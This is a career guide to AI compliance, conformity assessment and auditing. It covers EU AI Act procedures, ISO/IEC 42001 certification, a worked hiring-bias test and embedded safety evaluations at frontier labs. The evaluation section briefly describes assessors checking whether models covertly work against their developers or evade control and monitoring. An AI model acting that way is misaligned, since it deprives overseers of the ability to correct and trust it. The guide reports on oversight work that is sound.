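# Careers in AI compliance, conformity assessment and assurance

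## The rules that create the work and who must do the checking

AI compliance, conformity assessment and assurance involve bringing AI systems and the companies that build them into line with rules, and checking whether they comply. Lawyers, engineers, quality managers and auditors do this work. Similar jobs have existed for decades around medical devices, machinery and company accounts. They have reached AI through the EU's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI; and a September 2026 White House accord, in which six American companies promised to hire outside auditors. Only the AI Act is law, and it leaves most of the checking to the companies themselves, which largely determines where the jobs are.

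### The basic terms

Compliance is the work of meeting a set of rules. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets specified requirements. In an audit, someone examines evidence against criteria fixed beforehand, either as part of a conformity assessment or separately. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. Accreditation is an official finding that a certifying, testing or inspection body is competent and impartial. Assurance means measuring and evaluating a system or organisation and reporting the result, so others can judge how far to trust it.

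The AI Act adds two roles. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

Suppose a company makes a face-recognition system that football stadiums use to spot banned fans. Its own engineers and lawyers do the compliance work: they write the technical documentation, test the error rates and set up a complaints procedure. If the company needs outside approval, it goes to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments required by EU law. As part of the assessment, the notified body's staff conduct an audit, comparing the company's records and practice with the written requirements. If the requirements are met, the notified body issues a certificate. The national accreditation body has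 already accredited the notified body, which means it examined the notified body itself, not the face-recognition system, and found it competent. A stadium owner may later pay a testing firm to measure how often the system misidentifies people in a crowd in wet weather. No law requires the firm's report, and the work need not lead to a certificate. This testing is assurance in the ordinary sense, but people in the field also use the word for all the other activities in this example.

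The kind of accreditation an assessing body holds matters to anyone who wants to work for one. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the main kinds. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, services and processes, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that audit and certify management systems, the way an organisation runs itself. Testing laboratories and inspection bodies have their own standards. For outside assessment under the AI Act, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers ISO/IEC 17065, because the assessor has to judge the AI system's technical documentation as well as the organisation behind it.

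### When the duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Apart from its bans, its strictest requirements are for high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, education, hiring, credit and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law for that product requires an outside assessment.

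The rules for the listed uses were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal nine days before that date, moved their start to 2 December 2027 and the start for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were both late.

Much of the Act applies already. Its bans on certain practices and a duty concerning the AI literacy of staff have applied since February 2025. The European Union has since softened that duty, so providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. They require, among other things, telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot and marking AI-generated content.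 Providers whose generators were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking.

On the same day in December, a new ban took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Besides "nudification" apps, the ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Each provider therefore needs someone who can show now, rather than in 2027, that its safeguards are good enough.

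A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant start date may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For a few years, then, whether a change counts as significant will be a compliance question with a lot of money at stake.

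The rules for products may change again. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching parts of the AI Act.

### Who checks under Article 43

Article 43 assigns the checking according to why a system counts as high-risk.

| System | Procedure | Outside body | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and the other listed uses apart from biometrics | Internal control | None | 2 December 2027 |
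| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | Provider's choice | Optional | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | Assessment of quality management and technical documentation | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts, radio equipment and similar products | The product law's own procedure, with AI requirements added | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
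| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Rules for each sector, still to come | Depends on the sector | Machinery by 2 August 2028 |

Internal control is a conformity assessment that the provider carries out itself, so no outsider has to review the AI system before sale. For example, a company that sells CV-screening software checks its own technical documentation and quality management system (the documented policies, responsibilities and procedures for keeping its AI systems compliant), then declares that the software conforms.

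For biometric systems, the choice between internal control and a notified body depends on harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. A provider may choose either route if it has applied in full those standards or the common specifications that the Commission can adopt where standards are lacking. It must use a notified body if it has applied them only in part, or if it has nothing to apply because the standards do not exist yet.

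AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure set by that product's law. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards. The manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI can do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Notified bodies already designated under a product law may assess the AI in those products if their existing designation covered certain points of independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Union has also drawn up codes that define what each body may assess, by product law, type of biometric system and underlying technology, so a designation for lifts does not allow a body to assess emotion recognition systems.

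The European Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, and the Commission passes the job to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. The AI Office may also appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance.

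Much of the work is therefore done inside providers. Hiring, education and credit are large markets for AI, and in all of them the law requires the company that built the system to assess it. That company needs people who can run the whole procedure and tell a product team that a release has to wait. It can bring in consultants, but it remains responsible for the assessment.

A provider may conclude that its system, though on the list, poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that reasoning and register the system. Suppliers of models and tools must agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access they will give, so they also need staff who understand the requirements. The market for notified bodies is limited to biometrics and products. It has too few qualified bodies, but it is narrower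 than the phrase "AI auditor" suggests.

### Where the procedures fit AI badly

Jacobs, Kuch and their two co-authors work at DAkkS, the German accreditation body, but write in their own names. They made a table showing which assessment procedures in the AI Act and the product laws apply to which product categories. EU product law builds most of its procedures from eight standard modules, lettered A to H, which range from pure self-checking to full quality assurance. Every module appeared in the table, but H1, the variant closest to the AI Act's own outside assessment, was available for hardly anything besides lifts and cableways.

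Under a common combination, modules B and C, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then ensures that every unit matches it. This suits a gas boiler, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is inconclusive for an AI system that keeps learning in use or whose behaviour is hard to predict from inspection. They argue that an assessor of such a system also has to examine how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour, and return later to check whether it follows its procedures. The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning. Many products ship with a model that stays fixed between versions, and a substantial modification triggers a new assessment anyway.

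The law has since largely closed the gap they identified. Their article appeared a week before the final amendment and assessed the Commission's proposal, which added a check of the quality management system but dropped the mandatory examination of the AI system's technical documentation. They objected that this merely reversed the gap. For AI in products, the text the European Union adopted requires both, along with continuing surveillance of the quality management system. Internal control, the procedure for hiring and credit systems, did not change in this respect. The provider assesses the quality management system once, and there is no equivalent surveillance.

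The other criticism, which still stands, concerns which products count as high-risk. The AI Act relies on product law to decide this, so AI in a product that needs no outside assessment is not subject to the high-risk requirements, even where the AI is what makes the product dangerous. The worst case Jacobs and colleagues found is custom-made medical devices. Software made to order for one patient is in the highest risk class of medical device law if it informs decisions that could cause death. Yet custom-made devices need no outside assessment unless they are implants of that class, so the AI in this software is not high-risk under the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislator did not intend this, and they seem to be right.

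An accreditation body's field grows when more assessments go to outside assessors, so its staff's finding that there is too little outside assessment deserves some skepticism. The gap for custom-made devices, however, follows from comparing the two laws and does not depend on anyone's judgement.

The study warns people working inside a provider that the CE marking, which shows that a product may be sold in the EU, does not protect the company from product liability. A provider can follow the correct procedure exactly and still be liable for a defect that the procedure was not designed to find.

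### One standard with legal effect and one without

The AI Act sets broad requirements, such as "appropriate" risk management or accuracy, and leaves the detail to standards. Anyone who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption of conformity begins only when the Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard, as the European Commission notes in its standardisation request for the Act.

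The first standard to get this far is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced it in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector and covers how to define, implement and maintain the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

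The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a company with a flawless quality management system has not yet shown that its AI system is accurate or that its training data are fit for purpose. The official texts also differ on whether the presumption extends to Article 17. The Commission's request describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15, the requirements for the AI system itself, which leaves Article 17 out. The July amendment, however, also refers to a presumption for provider obligations, which include Article 17. In practice, following EN 18286 is the clearest way to show compliance with that article, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, presents it that way.

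Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft out for comment in May. Until the Official Journal cites standards or the Commission adopts common specifications for the remaining requirements, no provider of a biometric system can apply them in full. If that is still true in December 2027, all such providers will need a notified body.

ISO/IEC 42001 is older and better known than EN 18286, and people often confuse the two. It describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI, and an outside body can certify an organisation against it. A certificate creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, not a European one written at the Commission's request for the Act, and the Official Journal does not cite it for the Act. Even if a certificate did create that presumption,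 it could not replace the assessment of a product, because it covers the organisation and not any particular AI system.

Companies still buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, mainly for commercial reasons. They can get one now, while the AI Act's high-risk duties are a year or more away. The standard is the same across countries, and both deployers and providers can be certified. A customer's purchasing department can ask for the certificate instead of sending a long questionnaire. Much of the groundwork, such as listing AI systems, naming people responsible for them and setting up a routine for assessing risks, is also useful for Article 17 of the Act. Helping a company get certified is therefore useful preparation for the Act, as long as nobody tells the client that the certificate is enough to comply.

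### The White House accord

In the United States, demand for outside auditors rests on a promise, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, but the December announcement names SpaceX in place of xAI.

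The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four parts as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* adds some detail. The controls are to track each model's capabilities and alignment, meaning roughly whether it behaves as its developers intend. The staff in charge are to have enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside parties are to carry out assessments, and an independent board committee is to review the company's reports on its own progress.

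The accord had no dates, so the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first compliance review by the board committee.

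The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism to enforce it. Stan points out that it sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for finishing the audit. Neither reports any rule on who may act as auditor, whereas in the EU a member state must designate each notified body. Critics doubt how much such audits can achieve. For job seekers, the accord means that six wealthy companies need auditors within weeks but could lawfully stop using them later.

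As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law required them to hire outside auditors. States often revise such laws, so the current texts are worth checking.

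## How the work is done, step by step

Providers checking their own products, auditors certifying management systems and outside teams assessing frontier developers all compare a company's claims with the evidence it can provide. They differ in what they are allowed to examine, what they produce and how easily the company can overrule them.

### Internal control for a tool that ranks job applicants

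A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and the employer's recruiters interview the people near the top. Internal control is not yet compulsory for such a tool, so nobody has much experience of how the procedure fails. The weak points described here are therefore inferred from the rules.

The company starts by writing down the tool's intended purpose, because the classification and most of the tests depend on it. The amended Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines intended purpose as the use the provider describes in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. If the company advertises the tool as a way to find the best hires, it can hardly tell a regulator that the tool only sorts files. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists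 software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The exemption for systems without significant risk does not apply, because it excludes listed systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling.

Risk management comes next and continues for as long as the tool is on sale. The team lists what could go wrong, including through foreseeable misuse. For example, the software might mark applicants down for career breaks or misread foreign diplomas, or an employer might use it for jobs it wasn't tested for. The team estimates the probability and severity of each risk and chooses a countermeasure. Someone with authority then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk list never led to a change in the product, it is poor evidence that anyone used it.

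The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. In hiring, the hardest problem is usually what the model learned to predict. If the developers trained it on past hiring decisions, it will have learned the recruiters' preferences along with their judgement. The evidence is a record of where the data came from, who labelled them, which groups have little data and what the team did about it. Checking for bias by ethnicity or disability requires sensitive personal data, which the Act lets providers use for this purpose under strict conditions.

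For human oversight, recruiters must be able to understand the tool's limits, avoid relying on it too much and override it. The team can test this by giving recruiters a ranking with planted errors and counting how many they catch, which is much better evidence than a screenshot of an override button. The provider must also test accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy figures in the instructions. The provider records all of this in the technical documentation, along with the design, the standards applied and the plan for monitoring after sale, and keeps the file for ten years.

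### One test result that needs a judgement

Suppose the company tests the tool on 500 past applications. The tool shortlists 60 of 300 applicants from group A, or 20%, and 26 of 200 from group B, or 13%. The ratio of group B's rate to group A's is 0.65. At group A's rate, 40 people from group B would have made the shortlist.

The AI Act sets no numerical limit for this ratio. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the tool's purpose. EU discrimination law has no fixed figure either. It prohibits practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage unless there is an objective justification. The best-known figure comes from the United States, where federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The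 tool fails that test because group B would have needed 32 people on the shortlist, but the rule has no force in the EU.

Part of the gap may be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.43 to 0.99, so the data are consistent with anything from a severe disparity to almost none. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.04, just below the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. A common correction for small samples raises it to about 0.06, so anyone who can choose the test after seeing the results can decide whether the gap counts as significant.

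Qualifications could also explain the gap. Suppose 150 applicants in group A met the job's requirements, and everyone on the shortlist did too. If 65 people in group B met them, the tool shortlisted 40% of the qualified applicants in each group. If 100 did, it shortlisted 40% of those in group A but 26% of those in group B, so it treated equally qualified people differently. Even equal rates are reassuring only if the requirements are fair and a reliable judge decided who met them.

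The file can be complete whichever of these is true. It can contain the test plan, the figures, a risk-list entry for unequal shortlisting and the signature of the manager who accepted the remaining risk. With identical software, a company that had set its threshold at 0.6 would record a pass, and one that had set it at 0.8 would record a failure. A compliance officer can do the most good before the test, by getting agreement on the threshold, the statistical method and who can hold back the release if the result is bad.

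### From the Annex VI checks to monitoring after sale

Annex VI of the Act sets out three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, for which EN 18286 is the clearest guide. It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. It also verifies that the tool's design, development and monitoring after sale match the documentation. A mismatch is probably the most likely failure, because engineers keep changing a model after someone has documented it. A reviewer can look for one by tracing the version on sale back to a dataset, a test run and an approval.

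The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance. It adds the CE marking, in digital form for software, and registers itself and the tool in an EU database before the first sale.

After that, the provider has to collect and review experience from use. For a ranking tool, this means real shortlisting rates, which the employers hold, so the sales contract has to give the provider access to them. The definition of a serious incident in Osborne Clarke's text includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a ranking discriminates unlawfully, the provider may therefore have to report it to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of it.

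A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Quarterly retraining within limits described in the original file does not necessarily count, but selling the tool to rank employees for promotion does, because the purpose is new. If the company replaces the underlying language model, it has to rerun its tests, including the one that gave 0.65, to find out whether compliance is affected.

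### An ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit

Suppose the same company wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show its customers. It hires a certification body, whose auditors examine how the company manages AI: its policies, division of responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, and whether staff follow them. The auditors do not certify the ranking tool, or any model, as safe.

Certification bodies had a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ISO supplemented in July 2025 with ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for audits of AI management systems (ISO, 2025). To check certification bodies, India's accreditation board (NABCB) uses its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form that sets out clauses of both standards.

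The audit starts by setting its scope. The client writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and gives reasons for leaving others out. The certification body must make sure the scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A company can still have only one division certified, so a customer should read the statement as well as the certificate. The client must also declare in advance anything it cannot show, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body decides it cannot audit properly without this material, the audit cannot take place until the client gives access.

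In stage 1, the auditors mainly review documents to learn whether the client is ready and what evidence to look for later. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records, usually on site. They may do part of this remotely if they have first analysed the risks of doing so.

An auditor might ask for the test that gave 0.65 and trace how the company handled the result. If the company's own procedure requires a committee to review any ratio below 0.8, and the committee never saw this one, the auditor records a nonconformity. If the committee discussed the result and accepted it for stated reasons, the auditor may have nothing to record, even if others would think it a bad decision. This is the audit's greatest weakness, since a company can follow a good procedure and still reach a poor conclusion. NABCB's form also repeats a note from the general standard that a management system audit is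 not a legal compliance audit.

A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the client must correct it before certification. For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and make clear that it does not authorise product labelling. It normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once each calendar year, the first time within 12 months of the decision, and carry out a full recertification audit before the certificate expires.

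ISO/IEC 42006 also requires each auditor to have an education equivalent to university level, four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems. Each also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems, with at least ten audit days or three audits. No auditor has to know every area of AI, but the team as a whole must cover the client's technology and industry, including machine learning, bias, data quality and impact assessment. Until the end of 2027, prospective team leaders can count audits under the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 in place of AI audits, which gives security auditors an early advantage.

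Several rules protect impartiality. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Auditors may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a particular solution. People who have advised a client must normally wait two years before taking part in its audit. These rules do not remove the pressure that comes from being paid by the client.

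The certification body calculates the length of the audit using an annex to ISO/IEC 42006 and records its reasons. It considers the client's complexity, sites and outsourcing, the risks of its activities and the results of earlier audits. The audit team can divide the calculated time among its members but cannot reduce the total, and it schedules extra time if it has to evaluate corrections. This makes it harder for certification bodies to win clients by offering shorter audits.

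### Outside assessment of a frontier developer

Auditors of frontier developers have no comparable rulebook, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes one. Outside experts would get confidential information and use it to check a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that would do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in its adoption.

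An audit would begin with an agreed scope and level of assurance. The scope could include misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It should also cover models that the company uses only internally. Depending on the scope, the auditors might examine the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power or board records. They would also interview staff. They would choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's tests. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version. Each finding would come with conditions and would lapse when they no longer held, for instance after a change to the model.

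Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matched best practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information, less reliance on company statements and a broader look at the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors would be able to rule out any deception by the company that mattered.

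Current arrangements are a patchwork by comparison. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

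The assessors give some details of the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Other details come from two outside accounts, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI and Apollo at length.

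| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with internal tools, similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redaction of confidential information; limits on using talks with staff |
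| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including their raw reasoning | Redaction of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
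| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its own researchers and software inside OpenAI | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers; some findings to be public |

Apollo's assignment illustrates the daily work. The team looks for evidence against four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting control, that models do not attempt it even under tough tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The team can run its own experiments and talk to OpenAI's researchers, but it may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

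Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

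OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Under the ISO rules, an auditor who helped a client improve its systems in this way could not certify that client.

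Redaction can matter even when an assessor has seen a great deal. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a broader right than the one described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competing developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose how much was missing, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how far they are relying on METR's judgement, but they cannot check that judgement. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also rests on evidence that outsiders never see, but an accreditation body checks the certifier, and nobody does this for METR.

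Even with access, assessors face technical problems. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out at a conference covered by EconoTimes that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. An assessor who tests only a model can also miss the effect of the surrounding software, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Who should pay evaluators is also unsettled. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including with money.

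## Choosing a role and qualifying for it

A single CV-ranking tool can provide work for a compliance manager at the company that makes it, a privacy officer at an employer that uses it and an auditor at the body that certifies either company. These jobs require different backgrounds, and most people in them came from another profession.

### The employers compared

| Employer | Typical tasks | Background that fits |
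|---|---|---|
| Providers | Classify systems, agree test thresholds, keep the technical documentation true, run internal control | Product compliance, quality management, software testing |
| Deployers | List the AI systems in use, question suppliers, organise human oversight, train staff | Privacy, procurement, IT risk |
| Notified bodies | Assess biometric systems and AI in regulated products | Engineering in the product's field, plus machine learning |
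| Certification bodies | Audit management systems against ISO/IEC 42001 | Information security auditing |
| Accounting and consulting firms | Report on clients' controls, validate models, prepare clients for audits | Accounting, IT audit, data science |
| Frontier developers | Turn laws into internal controls, assess model risks, report incidents | Compliance in a regulated industry, or research engineering |
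| Independent evaluators | Design tests, run them on models, check developers' claims | Machine-learning research, security |
| Regulators | Request and examine files, investigate incidents, write guidance | Law, engineering, product inspection |
| Standards committees | Draft standards and settle comments on them | Long experience in one field |

Work on standards committees is rarely a job in itself. National standards bodies nominate the experts, whose employers usually pay for their time. Committee work is a good addition to an existing job because members learn what a standard will require long before it is published.

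Providers and deployers seldom have a separate AI department to apply to. In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), 22% of organisations said the privacy team had primary responsibility for AI governance, another 22% said legal and compliance, and 17% said IT. Companies typically give the work to existing staff first and hire later, so for many people the quickest way into the field is to volunteer for this work where they are already employed.

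Specialist posts at AI companies pay well. Inference Jobs' *EU AI Act Jobs* listed eight vacancies in 2026, including a security and compliance manager at Sierra in London for £175,000 to £205,000 and a privacy and AI counsel at Harvey for $210,000 to $265,000. These are only eight jobs on one board that caters to AI companies, so they don't show what a hospital or a bank pays.

Consultancies also want people who can sell. In 2026, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a vacancy for a head of AI assurance at Faculty, a London AI company. The duties included overseeing projects, building relationships with regulators and growing the business.

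### Frontier developers and Commitment 8

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives the clearest map of the jobs inside a frontier developer. Commitment 8 of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks companies that sign it to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause:

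- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body. Few people start a career there, but somebody has to prepare the committee's papers.
- Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research, and to the managers under them. Engineers and researchers who run safety measures work in this line.
- Support and monitoring belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development. Risk assessors and compliance officers usually sit here.
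- Assurance means telling the board whether all of this is adequate. A head of internal audit might do it, with outside auditors where appropriate.

The titles are examples, and smaller companies may use simpler arrangements. Under the code, companies should also give these people staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) has a detailed checklist of how a company should divide the four responsibilities, which can help anyone preparing for an interview.

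Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* job in Dublin, still advertised in August 2026, is a support and monitoring role. The officer builds the compliance programme for the AI Act and similar laws, tests internal controls on a schedule, keeps a log of contacts with regulators, trains staff and reports to the board. The salary is €200,000 to €255,000. Anthropic requires experience running a compliance programme in a regulated industry, dealing directly with regulators and presenting to a board. It prefers, but does not require, familiarity with how AI systems are developed. A compliance manager from a bank or a device maker is therefore closer to qualifying than a recent graduate who knows a lot about AI.

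The code's deadlines put pressure on staff. A company has two days to file an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must also generally update the safety report on its most capable models every six months. People who have handled product recalls or bank incidents have done similar work.

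### Accounting firms and the AICPA–AIUC offering

Accounting firms are adding AI to their existing assurance business. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, many offer impact and risk assessments and test whether models meet set criteria. PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* advertises reports on AI systems under the standards of the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Other firms certify organizations against AI governance standards. O'Bannon (2026) reports in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* that Aprio was accredited in July.

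The newest product is a joint certification from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI agents. They announced it on 19 October (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines two existing schemes, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). SOC 2 is an accountant's report on how a service company controls its information systems. AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard for AI agents, and it requires technical tests of the agent as well as documents. Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, describes the certification as a pilot and says the full launch is expected in early 2027.

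An AIUC-1 audit needs people with different skills. An accountant can examine who approved a change to an agent, but someone else has to try to make the agent leak customer data. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, presents such tests as AIUC-1's advantage over ISO/IEC 42001. But AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors and sells insurance, so it is less independent than an accredited ISO scheme. Shortly after KPMG had an agent certified, one of its specialists told CFO Dive that the certificate is evidence of rigour but does not eliminate risk.

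The same person can often work under several schemes. Schellman was the first body accredited by ANAB, an American accreditation board, to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and then became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor. A junior auditor at such a firm may work with more organisations in a year than an in-house specialist does in five years, but in less depth.

### How strong the demand is

The most quoted evidence of demand comes from a survey by Sentinella and colleagues, in which only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no more AI governance staff in the next 12 months. The report appeared in April 2025 (Treasury & Risk, 2025), but the survey dates from spring 2024. Its publishers are the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association that sells training and certificates, and Credo AI, which sells governance software. More importantly, organizations that need staff may not have the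 money to hire them. Only 23.5% of respondents named finding qualified people as a challenge.

In the UK, the government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, with about 12,500 employees, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. To help the industry grow, the government set out plans in September 2025 for a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, as groundwork for a certified profession. For anyone planning to work in Britain, it is worth checking how far these plans have progressed before paying for a private credential.

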